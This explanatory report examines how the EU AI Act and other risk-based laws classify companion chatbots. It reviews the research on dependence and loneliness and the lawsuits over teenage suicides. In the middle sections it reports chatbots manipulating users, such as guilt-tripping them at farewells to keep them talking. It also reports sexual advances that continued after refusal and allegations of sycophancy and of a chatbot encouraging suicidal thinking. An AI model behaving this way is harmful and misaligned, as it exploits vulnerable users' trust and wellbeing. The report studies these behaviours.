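# How risk-based AI laws classify companion chatbots in the EU, Korea, Canada and US states

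## What are companion chatbots, and how does risk-based regulation sort AI systems?

A companion chatbot is a conversational AI system that sustains a social or emotional relationship with a user. People treat them as friends, confidants, romantic partners or substitutes for a therapist. Today's companion chatbots run on large language models, which learn statistical patterns from huge amounts of text and use them to reply in ordinary language.

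The general AI laws that might apply to companion chatbots were written with other systems in mind. The European Union and South Korea have statutes that sort AI systems by risk and place the heaviest duties on the riskiest; a similar Canadian bill lapsed before passing. A typical high-risk system under such a law helps a bank, employer or public office make a decision about a person. Companion chatbots don't make such decisions, and the harm that people attribute to them develops over weeks or months of conversation. Many US states have legislated for chatbots directly. By the end of July 2026, 16 had passed chatbot laws, according to *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report from the Virginia legislature's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS).

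### Dedicated apps and general-purpose assistants

Two kinds of product fit the definition. A dedicated companion app, such as Replika, Nomi, Chai or Character.AI, is designed and sold by its provider for companionship. A general-purpose assistant, such as ChatGPT or Gemini, is marketed for writing, searching, coding and much else, but some users treat it as a friend or partner.

Many definitions of companion chatbots cover only dedicated apps. Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intimacy*, reserve the term for agents "designed for sustained social interaction", but note that people increasingly use general-purpose assistants for company too. JCOTS also defines a companion chatbot by its design and marketing, but concludes that the distinction is not meaningful for policy because the risks come from the language model and the design features, however the product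 is labelled. This is persuasive as an account of the harm but goes too far as a guide to the law, because a product's legal treatment depends largely on what its provider says it is for.

Estimates of how many people use chatbots for companionship or emotional support depend on the question asked. According to Pew survey figures quoted by JCOTS, about half of American adults use chatbots, and 14% use them for companionship or emotional support. In Britain, around a third of respondents told the government's AI Security Institute that they had used a chatbot for emotional support in the past year. The Bennett School of Public Policy's opinion piece *AI companions are breaking hearts. Policy hasn't noticed* (2025) describes a smaller UK survey of 750 people, which found that nearly one in 20 rely on AI for such support. The two British figures probably differ so much because the first includes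 anyone who used a chatbot for support in the past year, while the second includes only people who rely on AI for it.

A few design choices turn a text-producing tool into a social partner, and memory may be the most important. A language model on its own starts every conversation blank, so providers store details from earlier chats and supply them to the model with the new message. A reply can then mention last week's quarrel with a sister, which gives users the sense of talking to someone who knows them. Providers also give the chatbot a persona, using further training and a system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's words) to keep its name, temperament and manner of speech steady from day to day. Voice adds tone and timing, and lets people talk while they cook or lie awake. Some apps also send unprompted messages, so the user doesn't have to start the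 conversation.

Fraser and colleagues count all of these among the features of dedicated apps, along with expressions of affection and customisable avatars. They explain why the features work by drawing on an established line of psychological research known as the Media Equation. According to this research, language, interactivity and a recognisable social role are enough to trigger social responses automatically. Users typically know they are talking to software but respond socially anyway. People also don't have to be lonely or troubled to become attached. Fraser and colleagues report that people often begin with practical tasks and only later embrace the relationship, and that for many of them the chatbot supplements human company without replacing it.

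Two invented products make it easier to compare how different laws treat companion chatbots. Product A is a dedicated companion app, which its provider advertises as a partner who is always there. Each user chooses a name and face for a persona that persists between conversations. The app stores what users confide, speaks in the voice they picked, and messages them after a day of silence. Product B is a general-purpose assistant with memory and voice, which its provider sells for office work, study and household questions. One user first asks it to redraft her job applications. It keeps a record of the rejections, and she begins to talk to it about them. Some months later she speaks to it every night, calls it her partner and has mostly stopped seeing her friends. The provider has changed neither the product nor the advertising.

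### How a risk-based law sorts AI systems

Under risk-based regulation, a legislator names in advance the dangers that justify intervention, assigns types of AI system to tiers, and sets duties to match each tier. Bundesnetzagentur's *Risk levels*, a German federal regulator's guide to the EU AI Act, defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The guide sets out four levels. The Act bans some practices outright, such as social scoring. It allows high-risk systems only with a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the legal requirements. Other systems carry a transparency duty, meaning that users must be told they are dealing with an AI system. Systems such as spam filters carry no particular obligations.

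Risk-based regulation spares makers of spam filters the paperwork and lets supervisors focus on systems that could deprive someone of a livelihood. But somebody has to identify the dangers in advance. Fraser and colleagues describe risk regulation as an approach that targets relatively clearly defined risks and directs a company's compliance work at identifying, evaluating and managing them. Such an approach is likely to miss dangers that nobody has clearly defined.

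Legislators do not work out probability and severity afresh for every product. They rely on proxies, facts about a system that a provider or an official can establish before anyone has come to harm, and three of these do most of the sorting:

- Intended purpose is the use that the provider declares for the system, for instance in its instructions and advertising.
- Sector is the area of life in which the system operates. The German guide names health, energy, road traffic and air transport among the areas with strict rules.
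- A decision about a person is an outcome for a particular individual that the system determines or helps to determine, such as the result of a claim for welfare benefits.

A loan-scoring system is easy to classify by any of them. The provider builds it to estimate whether applicants will repay, and tells the bank so. It operates in consumer credit, where an error can keep someone from buying a home or starting a business. Its score leads to approval or rejection of a specific applicant. The provider knows all this before anyone applies, so it can learn its legal duties while designing the product. The Bundesnetzagentur gives credit scoring as an example of strict regulation. It classes chatbots in general as limited risk, though the classification of a companion chatbot depends on details of the Act.

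These proxies are of little use for classifying Product A. Its declared purpose is companionship, it belongs to no obviously sensitive sector, and it makes no decisions about its user. Even the purpose of Product B is hard to identify, because the provider offers it for almost anything and the user arrived at the use that matters on her own. The opinion piece from the Bennett School of Public Policy is not legal analysis, but it identifies the right difficulty when it says that the EU's approach "was built for traditional AI applications, not digital relationships".

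### Decision harm and relational harm

The difficulty comes from a mismatch between two kinds of harm. Decision harm comes from an AI-assisted decision about a person, such as a refused loan or job. Relational harm comes from an ongoing relationship with a chatbot, and includes emotional dependence, isolation, and delusions that the conversation reinforces.

Loan-scoring systems and companion chatbots differ in whom they affect. A bank uses a loan-scoring system, but the person it may hurt is the applicant, who may never see the software and has no way to decline it. That lack of choice is a large part of the case for protecting applicants by law. With a companion chatbot, the person who may come to depend on it is the user. She chose the product, may well enjoy it and may be paying for it, while her family and friends are affected indirectly. Legislators who want to protect her have to consider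 that she might not want the protection, which is a harder problem if she is an adult than if she is a child.

The harms also differ in timing. An applicant can contest a refusal from the date it is issued. The user of Product B went from finding the assistant useful to depending on it so gradually that nobody could say exactly when it happened. A pre-launch test in which people used the system for an hour would not have detected that change.

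Lending systems and companion chatbots differ most in how they can cause harm. A lending system turns an applicant's data into a score, and the score leads to a refusal. An auditor can change one field in the application and see whether the score changes. Any harm from a chatbot also depends on the user's own behavior. A reply affects her mood and what she discloses next, and the system stores what she discloses and uses it in later replies. Meanwhile, she goes out less, which leaves her more time to talk to the chatbot. Each message may be harmless by itself, and a bereavement or a lost job may be affecting her in the same way at the same time. JCOTS defines emotional and relational harms as the outcome of "complex interactions between humans and AI chatbots". It finds growing evidence that these harms correlate with chatbot use, but little evidence so far that particular design features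 cause harm across a whole population.

The contrast is only approximate. A refused loan can affect someone for years, and discrimination in lending may become visible only across thousands of files. A chatbot can also do serious damage with a single reply to a person in crisis. A provider can look for a dangerous reply and block it, but Fraser and colleagues argue that the risks of companion chatbots also include dependency by design and the gradual displacement of human relationships. Filtering individual messages does little to address those risks.

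### The deaths of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine

Legislators took up companion chatbots after a series of deaths. Fraser and colleagues observe that within six months the chatbots went from a "low-risk" application to one of the few that drew rapid, decisive regulation in several jurisdictions, and they attribute the change to these deaths. Two cases, both involving teenagers, bear on how the law should classify such products.

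Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, used Character.AI, a dedicated app for chatting with characters made mostly by users. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google in October 2024. She alleged that he died by suicide because of extensive and deeply intimate interactions with the app's chatbots (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). The parties settled, so no jury decided whether the chatbots caused his death.

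Other families also sued. On 12 October 2026, the company announced in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that it had entered bankruptcy proceedings, citing "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". By 2 December it had a buyer for the platform, at a little over $32 million. According to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the new owner will keep the service running, but the deal excludes the accounts of users under 18. The bankruptcy court must still approve the sale, and a hearing is due on 7 and 8 December.

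Adam Raine, 16, died by suicide in April 2025. He had been talking to ChatGPT, a general-purpose assistant. His parents sued OpenAI that August for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025). They allege that the chatbot encouraged his suicidal thinking and dissuaded him from telling them about it, according to the encyclopedia article *Raine v. OpenAI*. On the day they filed, OpenAI published a post about safeguards it hoped to improve, including easier access to emergency services.

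In San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), dated 3 February, Judge Stephen Murphy grouped the Raines' suit with 11 other ChatGPT cases to be handled together. OpenAI supported the move and Adam's father opposed it. The order also paused all 12 cases until a trial judge took over. By early August, Judge Ethan Schulman had taken over and approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

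The plaintiffs' petition for coordination describes ChatGPT as something much like Product B. It alleges that ChatGPT fostered psychological dependency through a persistent memory that "stockpiled intimate personal details", human-like mannerisms and flattery, and constant availability that could replace human relationships. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a post on a law professors' blog, cautions that such a motion is inherently partisan. According to the post, three of the five people whose deaths figure in the petition were adults, the eldest aged 48, so a law that protects only minors would not have covered most of them.

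Fraser and colleagues seem right to call the Setzer and Raine deaths, and several other cases, "sentinel events". Such cases reveal plausible ways that companion chatbots could seriously harm people in a vulnerable state, but they do not establish that the chatbots generally cause such outcomes.

Governments as well as families are now suing. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, mainly over safety claims they call unfounded. The states also cite the models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company was trying to manipulate users and make them dependent. Private plaintiffs filed four more suits the same day, and the organisation behind those suits expects them to become part of the San Francisco proceeding.

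## What evidence is there that relationships with chatbots cause harm?

The lawsuits over chatbots concern what happened to particular people, but a regulator who has to classify a whole product needs to know how it affects users in general, and compared with what. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a chatbot harms someone if that person ends up worse off overall than they would have been without it or with a more responsibly designed version. Evidence that users would be better off with no chatbot supports restricting access, while evidence that they would be better off with a different design supports rules on design.

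Randomised trials can test both comparisons because they assign products by chance, which makes the groups otherwise alike. But the main trials so far have lasted three or four weeks, and relational harm is thought to build up over months. Surveys can follow users for a year, but they leave it unclear whether chatbots made people lonely or lonely people sought out chatbots.

### Randomised trials

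Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran the most informative trial, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They made Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, a general-purpose model, warmer or colder by shifting its internal activations along a chosen direction (the "steering vector" of the title). The warm versions joked, simulated emotion and claimed to have had personal experiences, while the cold ones were formal. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults talked to one of five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday. The researchers randomly assigned the version, whether participants discussed their own lives or UK policy debates, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier sessions.

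Warm chatbots made people more attached. On scales of 0 to 100, their users scored about six points higher than users of the cold versions on both sadness when conversations ended and wanting AI companionship in future. But the warm versions' lead on how engaging people found them shrank from 11 points to 4 by the twentieth session. Kirk and colleagues compare this with addiction, in which people can go on wanting something that they like less and less. They report a similar pattern in 23% of all participants, who grew sadder at parting over the month while rating the chatbot lower. They calculate that one extra person shows this pattern for every 23 given a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, and call this figure the "number needed to harm", a term from epidemiology. The term is too strong here, because people who show the pattern may not have come to any harm.

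After four weeks, the warm and cold groups had the same emotional health, with a margin of error of 0.05 standard deviations either way, so any average difference must be tiny. However, people who had talked about personal matters ended up slightly worse off than people who had talked about policy. Kirk and colleagues compared both with a separate group of 1,506 people who had only one conversation all month. By that comparison, the people who talked about policy had improved a little and those who talked about personal matters had not changed, which suggests that the personal conversations failed to help rather than caused harm. This comparison is weaker than the rest because people were not randomly assigned between the studies.

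*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also reports a four-week trial, run by a team from MIT and OpenAI with 981 participants. The researchers varied whether people used text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and whether their conversations were personal, non-personal or open-ended. Neither the mode nor the type of conversation had a significant effect on loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. Participants who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, but the researchers did not randomly assign how much people used it, so this is no stronger evidence than a survey finding. Every participant used a chatbot, so the trial can't show how they would have fared without one.

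A smaller trial did include people without a chatbot. For 21 days, 183 participants spent at least ten minutes a day either chatting with an AI companion or playing word games. According to the summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the companion had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or human relationships. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion. A trial this small could have missed a modest effect, but the result counts against any claim that companion chatbots are inherently addictive.

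These trials give no sign that a few weeks with a chatbot makes the average adult lonelier, but they provide very little evidence about rare, serious harm. If one user in ten thousand came to serious harm, a trial of 2,000 people would most likely include no such case, and Kirk and colleagues monitored their participants throughout to keep them safe.

### Studies that follow users for longer

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 adult users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who used the chatbots intensively at the start tended to continue, and those who continued reported lower well-being, even after the researchers adjusted for their initial well-being. The same was true of people who used the chatbots for companionship or confided in them. Spending less time with other people in person accounted for most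 of the link.

The effects are small. A user one standard deviation above the average in early use would have well-being about 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations lower a year later, through continued use. The study also lost 63% of its participants, mostly because they had left the recruitment platform. A more serious problem is that the researchers asked about time with other people only in the second survey, alongside the final questions on chatbot use and well-being. The answers are therefore equally consistent with someone neglecting her friends for a chatbot and with someone turning to a chatbot after her friends moved away.

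Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, examined whether chatbot use makes people lonelier or loneliness leads people to use chatbots. They followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months and found some support for both, depending on how they measured loneliness. On a single question about emotional isolation, people who increased their use of social chatbots later felt lonelier. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection. Folk and Dunn call their analysis exploratory and urge caution. PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* adds that the data are observational and entirely self-reported.

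Researchers at Aalto University in Finland studied Replika users' Reddit posts instead of relying on self-report, and compared these users over time with similar people who did not use the app. The Replika users' posts came to contain more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts than those of the comparison groups. *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*, an announcement from the Finnish research institute HIIT, describes the findings as causal. But in the team's interviews with 18 companion users, people often said they had started using the chatbot after a bereavement or a break-up. Such an event could lead someone both to start using Replika and to write more distressed posts, and matching people on their earlier posts would not necessarily account for it.

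Together, the longer studies make it plausible that heavy, continued use leaves some people slightly worse off, but they don't establish it. They also don't show an effect large enough to justify treating every user as in danger.

### Evidence of benefit

The best evidence of benefit is for short-term relief of loneliness. *AI Companionship I*, a review by the Khazanah Research Institute, a Malaysian policy institute, reports that an AI companion can relieve loneliness about as well as talking to another person. It also notes that companions support people who have few others to turn to. Chatbots are available at any hour and cost little. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people also felt better immediately after talking to a warm chatbot than after talking to a cold one, by about 2.5 points out of 100, though the difference shrank over the month.

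*From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which users credit companion chatbots with easing suicidal thoughts. Neither this testimony nor testimony about harm can show what would have happened without the chatbot, and a regulator who takes one seriously ought to take the other seriously as well.

The findings on benefit and harm conflict less than they first appear to, because a conversation can relieve loneliness briefly without reducing it in the long term, and both could be true of the same user. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* quotes one of the Character.AI researchers calling AI companionship a "social snack". The comparison fits the trial evidence fairly well, although such companionship may do no harm to someone who also has human relationships. Nobody yet knows what determines whether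 a chatbot supplements a user's human relationships or replaces them.

### Manipulative design

There is stronger evidence about what companion chatbots do than about how they affect users. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six popular companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. A language model played the user, exchanged four rounds of messages with the chatbot and then said it was leaving. The researchers repeated this 200 times for each app and classified the replies by hand. They counted a reply as manipulative if, for instance, it made the user feel guilty for leaving or hinted at something the user would miss.

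In a study by De Freitas and colleagues, PolyBuzz gave manipulative replies to 59% of farewells, Talkie to 57%, Replika to 31%, Character.AI to 26.5% and Chai to 13.5%. Flourish gave none. The study's headline average of 37% excludes Flourish, and including it lowers the average to 31%. Flourish is a wellness app owned by a public benefit corporation, and unlike the other five, it sold no premium extras at the time. The researchers infer that the tactics depend on the provider's goals. One app is weak evidence for that, but it does show that a companion app can operate without these tactics.

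The researchers then tested whether the tactics work. They had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion built for the experiment, say goodbye, and receive one of six randomly chosen replies. When the chatbot gave a neutral farewell, people stayed for 16 seconds and sent 0.2 further messages on average. When it answered that it wanted to say one more thing, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6. Curiosity drove that effect, anger explained some of the extra messages people sent after pushier replies, and enjoyment explained neither.

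This is good causal evidence that a chatbot's wording can keep people talking after they have decided to stop. But the extra conversation lasted only a minute or so, with an unfamiliar chatbot, and the researchers did not look for lasting harm. Users also said goodbye in only 12% to 23% of conversations in the three sets that De Freitas and colleagues checked, though the rate passed half in the longest exchanges.

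*Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort et al., 2026) examined the interfaces of Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi instead of their conversations. The researchers followed a script in each app, from signing up to cancelling a paid subscription, and recorded dark patterns, which are interface designs that steer choices or information to the designer's benefit at the user's expense. They found many in all five apps, including 87 in the category of misleading, hidden or delayed information. Linky, for example, has slot-machine games, and HiWaifu suggests similar characters when a user closes a chat. An inspector could do a similar audit without a theory of psychological harm, but for the same reason the audit can't show whether any of these features hurt anyone. Other researchers have found dark patterns in shopping sites, social media and video games, so only part of the problem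 is specific to companion apps.

*The Dark Side of AI Companionship* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) draws on the largest collection of companion conversations, 35,390 excerpts that 10,149 Replika users posted on Reddit between 2017 and 2023. With help from GPT-4o, the researchers identified harmful behaviour by the chatbot in 29.3% of the excerpts. Users chose which moments to share, so this figure doesn't measure how often Replika behaved harmfully overall. It may be too high even for the excerpts, since people who coded a random 2,000 by hand found harm in 454, or 23%.

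About a third of the harmful excerpts involved harassment or violence, including sexual advances that continued after the user said no. A quarter involved "relational transgressions", such as the chatbot changing the subject when a parent said her daughter was being bullied. Manipulation made up 3.5%. Most of these faults are visible in a single reply, so a provider could in principle filter them out.

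### How many people are affected, and how to measure dependence

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.15% show heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so each figure represents over a million people (Dataconomy, *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts*, 2025).

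The suicide figure shows how often people use a general-purpose assistant in conversations where a bad reply could do serious harm. It is not evidence that ChatGPT makes people suicidal, because any service with that many users will include people in despair, and some of them will say so. The attachment figure is harder to interpret because it depends on where OpenAI drew the line between attachment and ordinary use.

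Researchers draw that line in several ways. Most ask users to rate their own feelings. Kirk and colleagues also tested behaviour by letting participants spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot on the last day. About 44% did so, and they reported far more sadness about the parting than those who simply left. But people are polite even to machines, so a goodbye may reflect only politeness.

Nguyen and colleagues looked for signs of dependence in 114 conversations that 110 adults had donated from Character.AI and Replika. They distinguish emotional reliance, which may do no harm, from overreliance, which is compulsive, crowds out other people or weakens the user's own judgement. At least one of 14 behaviours that could signal overreliance appeared in 63.2% of the conversations. Visible relational harm, which they recorded separately, appeared in 12 conversations (10.5%). Open-source language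 models could recognise 12 of the 14 behaviours satisfactorily in at least one set-up.

A provider could therefore scan for warning signs automatically, but it would flag far more people than are coming to harm. On these numbers, a system that reacted to any single sign would flag nearly two thirds of conversations, so Nguyen and colleagues recommend acting on patterns that recur and build on each other. Their data are a weak basis for studying such patterns, because half of the 63 participants whose records had usable dates had chat histories spanning about two and a half hours or less. The sample also leaves out conversations that consisted only of role-play, which is a large part of what people do on Character.AI.

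### Does harm depend on design, time or the user?

A chatbot's design affects how attached people become to it. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, moderately warm chatbots produced the most attachment, and the warmest version put people off. A provider that toned down an extravagantly affectionate chatbot might therefore make it more compelling. Participants noticed when the chatbot remembered them, and memory made it seem a little more like a friend, but it had no detectable effect on their well-being. Warm versions without any memory also seemed more personal than cold ones. Four weeks may be too short for memory to show its full effect, but the trial gives little support to a rule aimed at memory alone.

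Providers can change such behaviour quickly. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* compares two versions of GPT-5 from August and October 2025, seven weeks apart. On the company's own test of avoiding emotional reliance, the score rose from 0.507 to 0.976, where 1 is perfect. OpenAI cautions that the test is new and that its error rates don't represent average use. The test measures the model's replies, so the higher score doesn't show that users became less dependent.

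Duration of use also matters. After a month, people who talked to a warm chatbot every weekday were keener on AI companionship, but people who had talked to one only once were not. On the day the Raine family sued, OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most*, which put safeguards in long conversations first on its list of things to improve. Manipulation does not require long use, since the farewell tactics appeared after only four exchanges. No study has identified a number of hours or weeks at which use becomes harmful, so any legal limit on duration would have to rest on judgement.

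Differences between users may matter most, but they are the least understood. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, people who trusted the chatbot more and felt more drawn to it were also more dependent on it. In the word-game trial, people who wanted social contact saw the companion as more human, and people who saw it as more human reported larger effects on their dealings with others. Neither pattern would let a provider predict which customers will be harmed.

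The biggest gap in this evidence concerns age. The studies by Kirk, Folk and Dunn, Nguyen, De Freitas (on farewells) and Zhang (on Character.AI) all looked at adults, while the deaths that prompted legislators to act included those of two teenagers. Rauh and colleagues cite a survey of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 in which 72% had used an AI companion at least once and 52% were regular users. There may be good reasons to protect children before better evidence is available, but legislators who do so are acting mainly as a precaution.

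### General-purpose assistants

People also become attached to general-purpose assistants. Among the adults in Kirk and colleagues' main trial who had already used AI for company or emotional support, 68% had used a general-purpose assistant and 5% a product designed for companionship. The researchers also scored 100 leading models released between 2023 and 2025 for behaviour that encourages a relationship with the user. The scores rose by almost a point a year on a ten-point scale. By 2025 the typical model was a little over halfway from Llama's default behaviour to the level of warmth that produced the most attachment in the trial.

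People also come to rely on chatbots for companionship without having looked for it, like the invented user of Product B. Among Character.AI users, those who used the chatbots most intensively at the start relied on them more for companionship a year later, whatever their reason for signing up. Zhang and colleagues conclude that safety tests should consider how people use a system as well as the role its provider intended. Their survey covers only Character.AI, so applying its findings to ChatGPT is an inference, though a reasonable one given Kirk's results.

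About 15% of ChatGPT conversations seek life advice, and nearly half of those concern relationships and other problems between people, according to an internal OpenAI document that The New York Times obtained. *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals* (Faisal, 2026) summarises the newspaper's report. These figures cover requests for advice, so they do not measure how many people treat the chatbot as a companion.

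The evidence on manipulative design is much more one-sided, because De Freitas and Rauh and their colleagues both deliberately studied dedicated apps. Their findings can't be carried over to assistants such as ChatGPT or Gemini. With both kinds of product, however, the provider can end or alter the relationship. Eom, Renner and Chinn (2026) interviewed 20 long-term users of both kinds for *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality*. They treat emotional dependence as a risk, but count the distress people feel when a provider removes their companion as harm that has already happened. The provider of a dedicated app has a commercial reason to keep the companion recognisable. OpenAI, for which companionship is incidental, retired its GPT-4o model, citing product consolidation, and users who had grown attached to it protested. A regulator that orders a provider to make a chatbot less affectionate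 could cause the same distress in the people it means to protect.

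## Which risk tier of the EU AI Act does a companion chatbot fall into?

Almost every companion chatbot falls into the EU AI Act's transparency tier, where the provider's main duty is to tell users that they are talking to an AI. A few could be high-risk because they read emotions from a user's voice or face, or because their providers offer them as treatment for an illness. The Act classifies products mainly by what their providers intend them for, so the evidence about loneliness and dependence has little effect on a chatbot's tier.

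The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, the Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose AI models by their capabilities. The risk tiers apply only to systems, which are the products people use, such as ChatGPT or a companion app. Both of these products can run on the same underlying model, such as one of OpenAI's GPTs.

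The European Commission's online overview, *AI Act*, lists nine banned practices, including harmful manipulation and the exploitation of vulnerable people. A chatbot that breached either of these bans would be illegal even if its provider complied with the rest of the Act. The Commission draws the Act's four risk tiers as a pyramid, which is slightly misleading because the transparency duties from the tier below also apply to a high-risk chatbot.

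### The transparency tier

A companion chatbot falls above the Act's lowest risk tier, which includes spam filters, because Article 50(1) covers every AI system that a provider intends to interact directly with people. The provider must make sure that users know they are dealing with AI, unless this would be obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" in the circumstances. This duty has applied to both dedicated apps and general-purpose assistants since 2 August 2026.

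The exception for cases where it is obvious that the user is talking to software may not cover every companion app. Someone who has just chosen her partner's face from a menu probably knows that he is software, but a provider whose system is meant for people who are vulnerable because of age or disability has to take their characteristics into account. An explainer on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a site that the Future of Life Institute runs, argues that providers of chatbots used for emotional support should not assume this is always obvious, since children and elderly people can be expected to be among the users.

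The Commission published its final guidelines on Article 50 on 20 July 2026. They are not binding, but the Commission intends them to shape how national authorities enforce the duty to tell users they are talking to an AI system, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood's commentary, *EU AI Act Update*. A provider can satisfy the duty by having the chatbot say so at the start of each conversation. Over a long series of conversations, the provider may have to keep reminding users, particularly those who are in distress or at risk of becoming attached.

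The guidelines therefore give attachment some legal weight, but within a duty meant to prevent deception. Repeated reminders that the chatbot is software do little to remedy most relational harm, because users typically know this already. A notice may do more for a young child or for someone who has come to believe that the chatbot is conscious.

Other duties in Article 50 apply to some companions. Article 50(2) requires providers to mark synthetic text, audio, images and video in a machine-readable way. The marking mainly helps people who come across the output elsewhere and does little for the user who asked for it. Providers whose systems were on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to comply. Article 50(3) requires a business that uses emotion recognition to inform the people exposed to it.

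The Article 50 tier does not require providers to assess risks before launch, study how months of use affect people, or report cases where a user is harmed. Article 50 does not stop a provider from designing a chatbot to remember confidences, simulate affection and message users after a day's silence, provided they know they are dealing with AI.

### How intended purpose decides high-risk status

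High-risk status brings much heavier obligations. Besides the conformity assessment, the provider must run a risk management system, follow data governance practices, keep technical documentation and automatic logs, allow for human oversight, and reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A system can be high-risk under Article 6(2), which covers the uses listed in Annex III, or Article 6(1), which covers AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate.

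Intended purpose is central to both, and it depends on the provider's instructions, promotional and sales materials, statements and technical documentation. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published on 19 May 2026, gives the most detailed account of how this works. Under the draft, the provider classifies its own system before putting it on the market, and national market surveillance authorities can check the classification.

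How customers later use a product does not normally change its tier. The Act uses the term "reasonably foreseeable misuse" for foreseeable uses outside the intended purpose. This is the Act's closest category for a user growing attached to an AI office assistant, although "misuse" describes that attachment poorly.

The draft guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission took comments until 23 July and has said it will adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor. As of early December it does not appear to have done so, and details could still change.

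### Annex III and emotion recognition

Annex III does not list companionship. It covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the administration of justice and democratic processes. Within each area it lists specific uses, such as evaluating exam results, selecting job applicants or assessing creditworthiness. The list is exhaustive, and the Commission can extend it only through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. Roeingh (2026) observes in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* that legislators did not design the Act with relationships between people and conversational AI in mind.

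A companion chatbot can still qualify through one of its features. Point 1(c) of Annex III makes emotion recognition high-risk, and the Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers people's emotions or intentions "on the basis of their biometric data". The European Commission applies this to companions directly in its draft. It writes that the Act does not specifically classify "language-based AI social companions" as high-risk, but that some might be, if their providers intend them to infer emotions from voice or video calls. (The draft cites point 1(b) here, which concerns biometric categorisation. This looks like a slip.)

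Biometric data are personal data that come from technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. EU data protection law counts such data as biometric only if they can uniquely identify a person. The AI Act drops that condition, so a provider can't avoid the definition by showing that its voice analysis never identifies the speaker.

Suppose a user tells her companion chatbot "I'm fine" when she is sad. If she types it and the chatbot infers her sadness from the words and the earlier conversation, it has used no biometric data. If it infers her sadness from the rhythm of her typing, it has used biometric data, because the Commission treats keystrokes as a behavioural characteristic. The same is true if it relies on the flatness of her voice on a call. The Commission's example of text analysis is a system that judges the tone of an article. A chatbot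 that follows a person's moods from text is quite different, but under the definition it doesn't use biometric data either.

This boundary makes sense given the Commission's concerns about emotion recognition. The Commission doubts the scientific basis of such systems, because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and considers them intrusive and unreliable. Those concerns are good reasons to worry about a camera that judges whether a stranger is aggressive, but they are less relevant to a companion chatbot, where an accurate reading may be more dangerous than a mistaken one. A provider that could reliably tell when a user was lonely could time its messages and offers for those moments, and what the user has confided in months of typed messages is probably a better guide to loneliness than the pitch of their voice.

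Voice products will be hard to classify. Those that convert speech into text and pass only the words to the language model are probably outside the definition of emotion recognition, although the draft doesn't discuss them. Others feed the sound itself into a model that can respond to tone. Under the draft, detecting a raised voice or a whisper is not emotion recognition unless the system infers an emotion from it. A companion that speaks more quietly when the user whispers would therefore fall outside the definition. A companion that infers from a shaking voice that the user is upset, and comforts them, would be high-risk if the provider intended it to work that way. An advertisement promising that the companion "hears how you feel" would be strong evidence of that intent.

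The Commission's examples of high-risk emotion recognition include a smartwatch that monitors mood from voice or heart rate to help wearers understand and improve their emotional state, and a game system that tracks players' faces and posture to measure excitement or frustration. The smartwatch is high-risk even if only the wearer sees the results. Physical states do not count as emotions, so a companion chatbot could infer from a user's voice that she is tired without becoming high-risk, but inferring that she is sad would make it high-risk.

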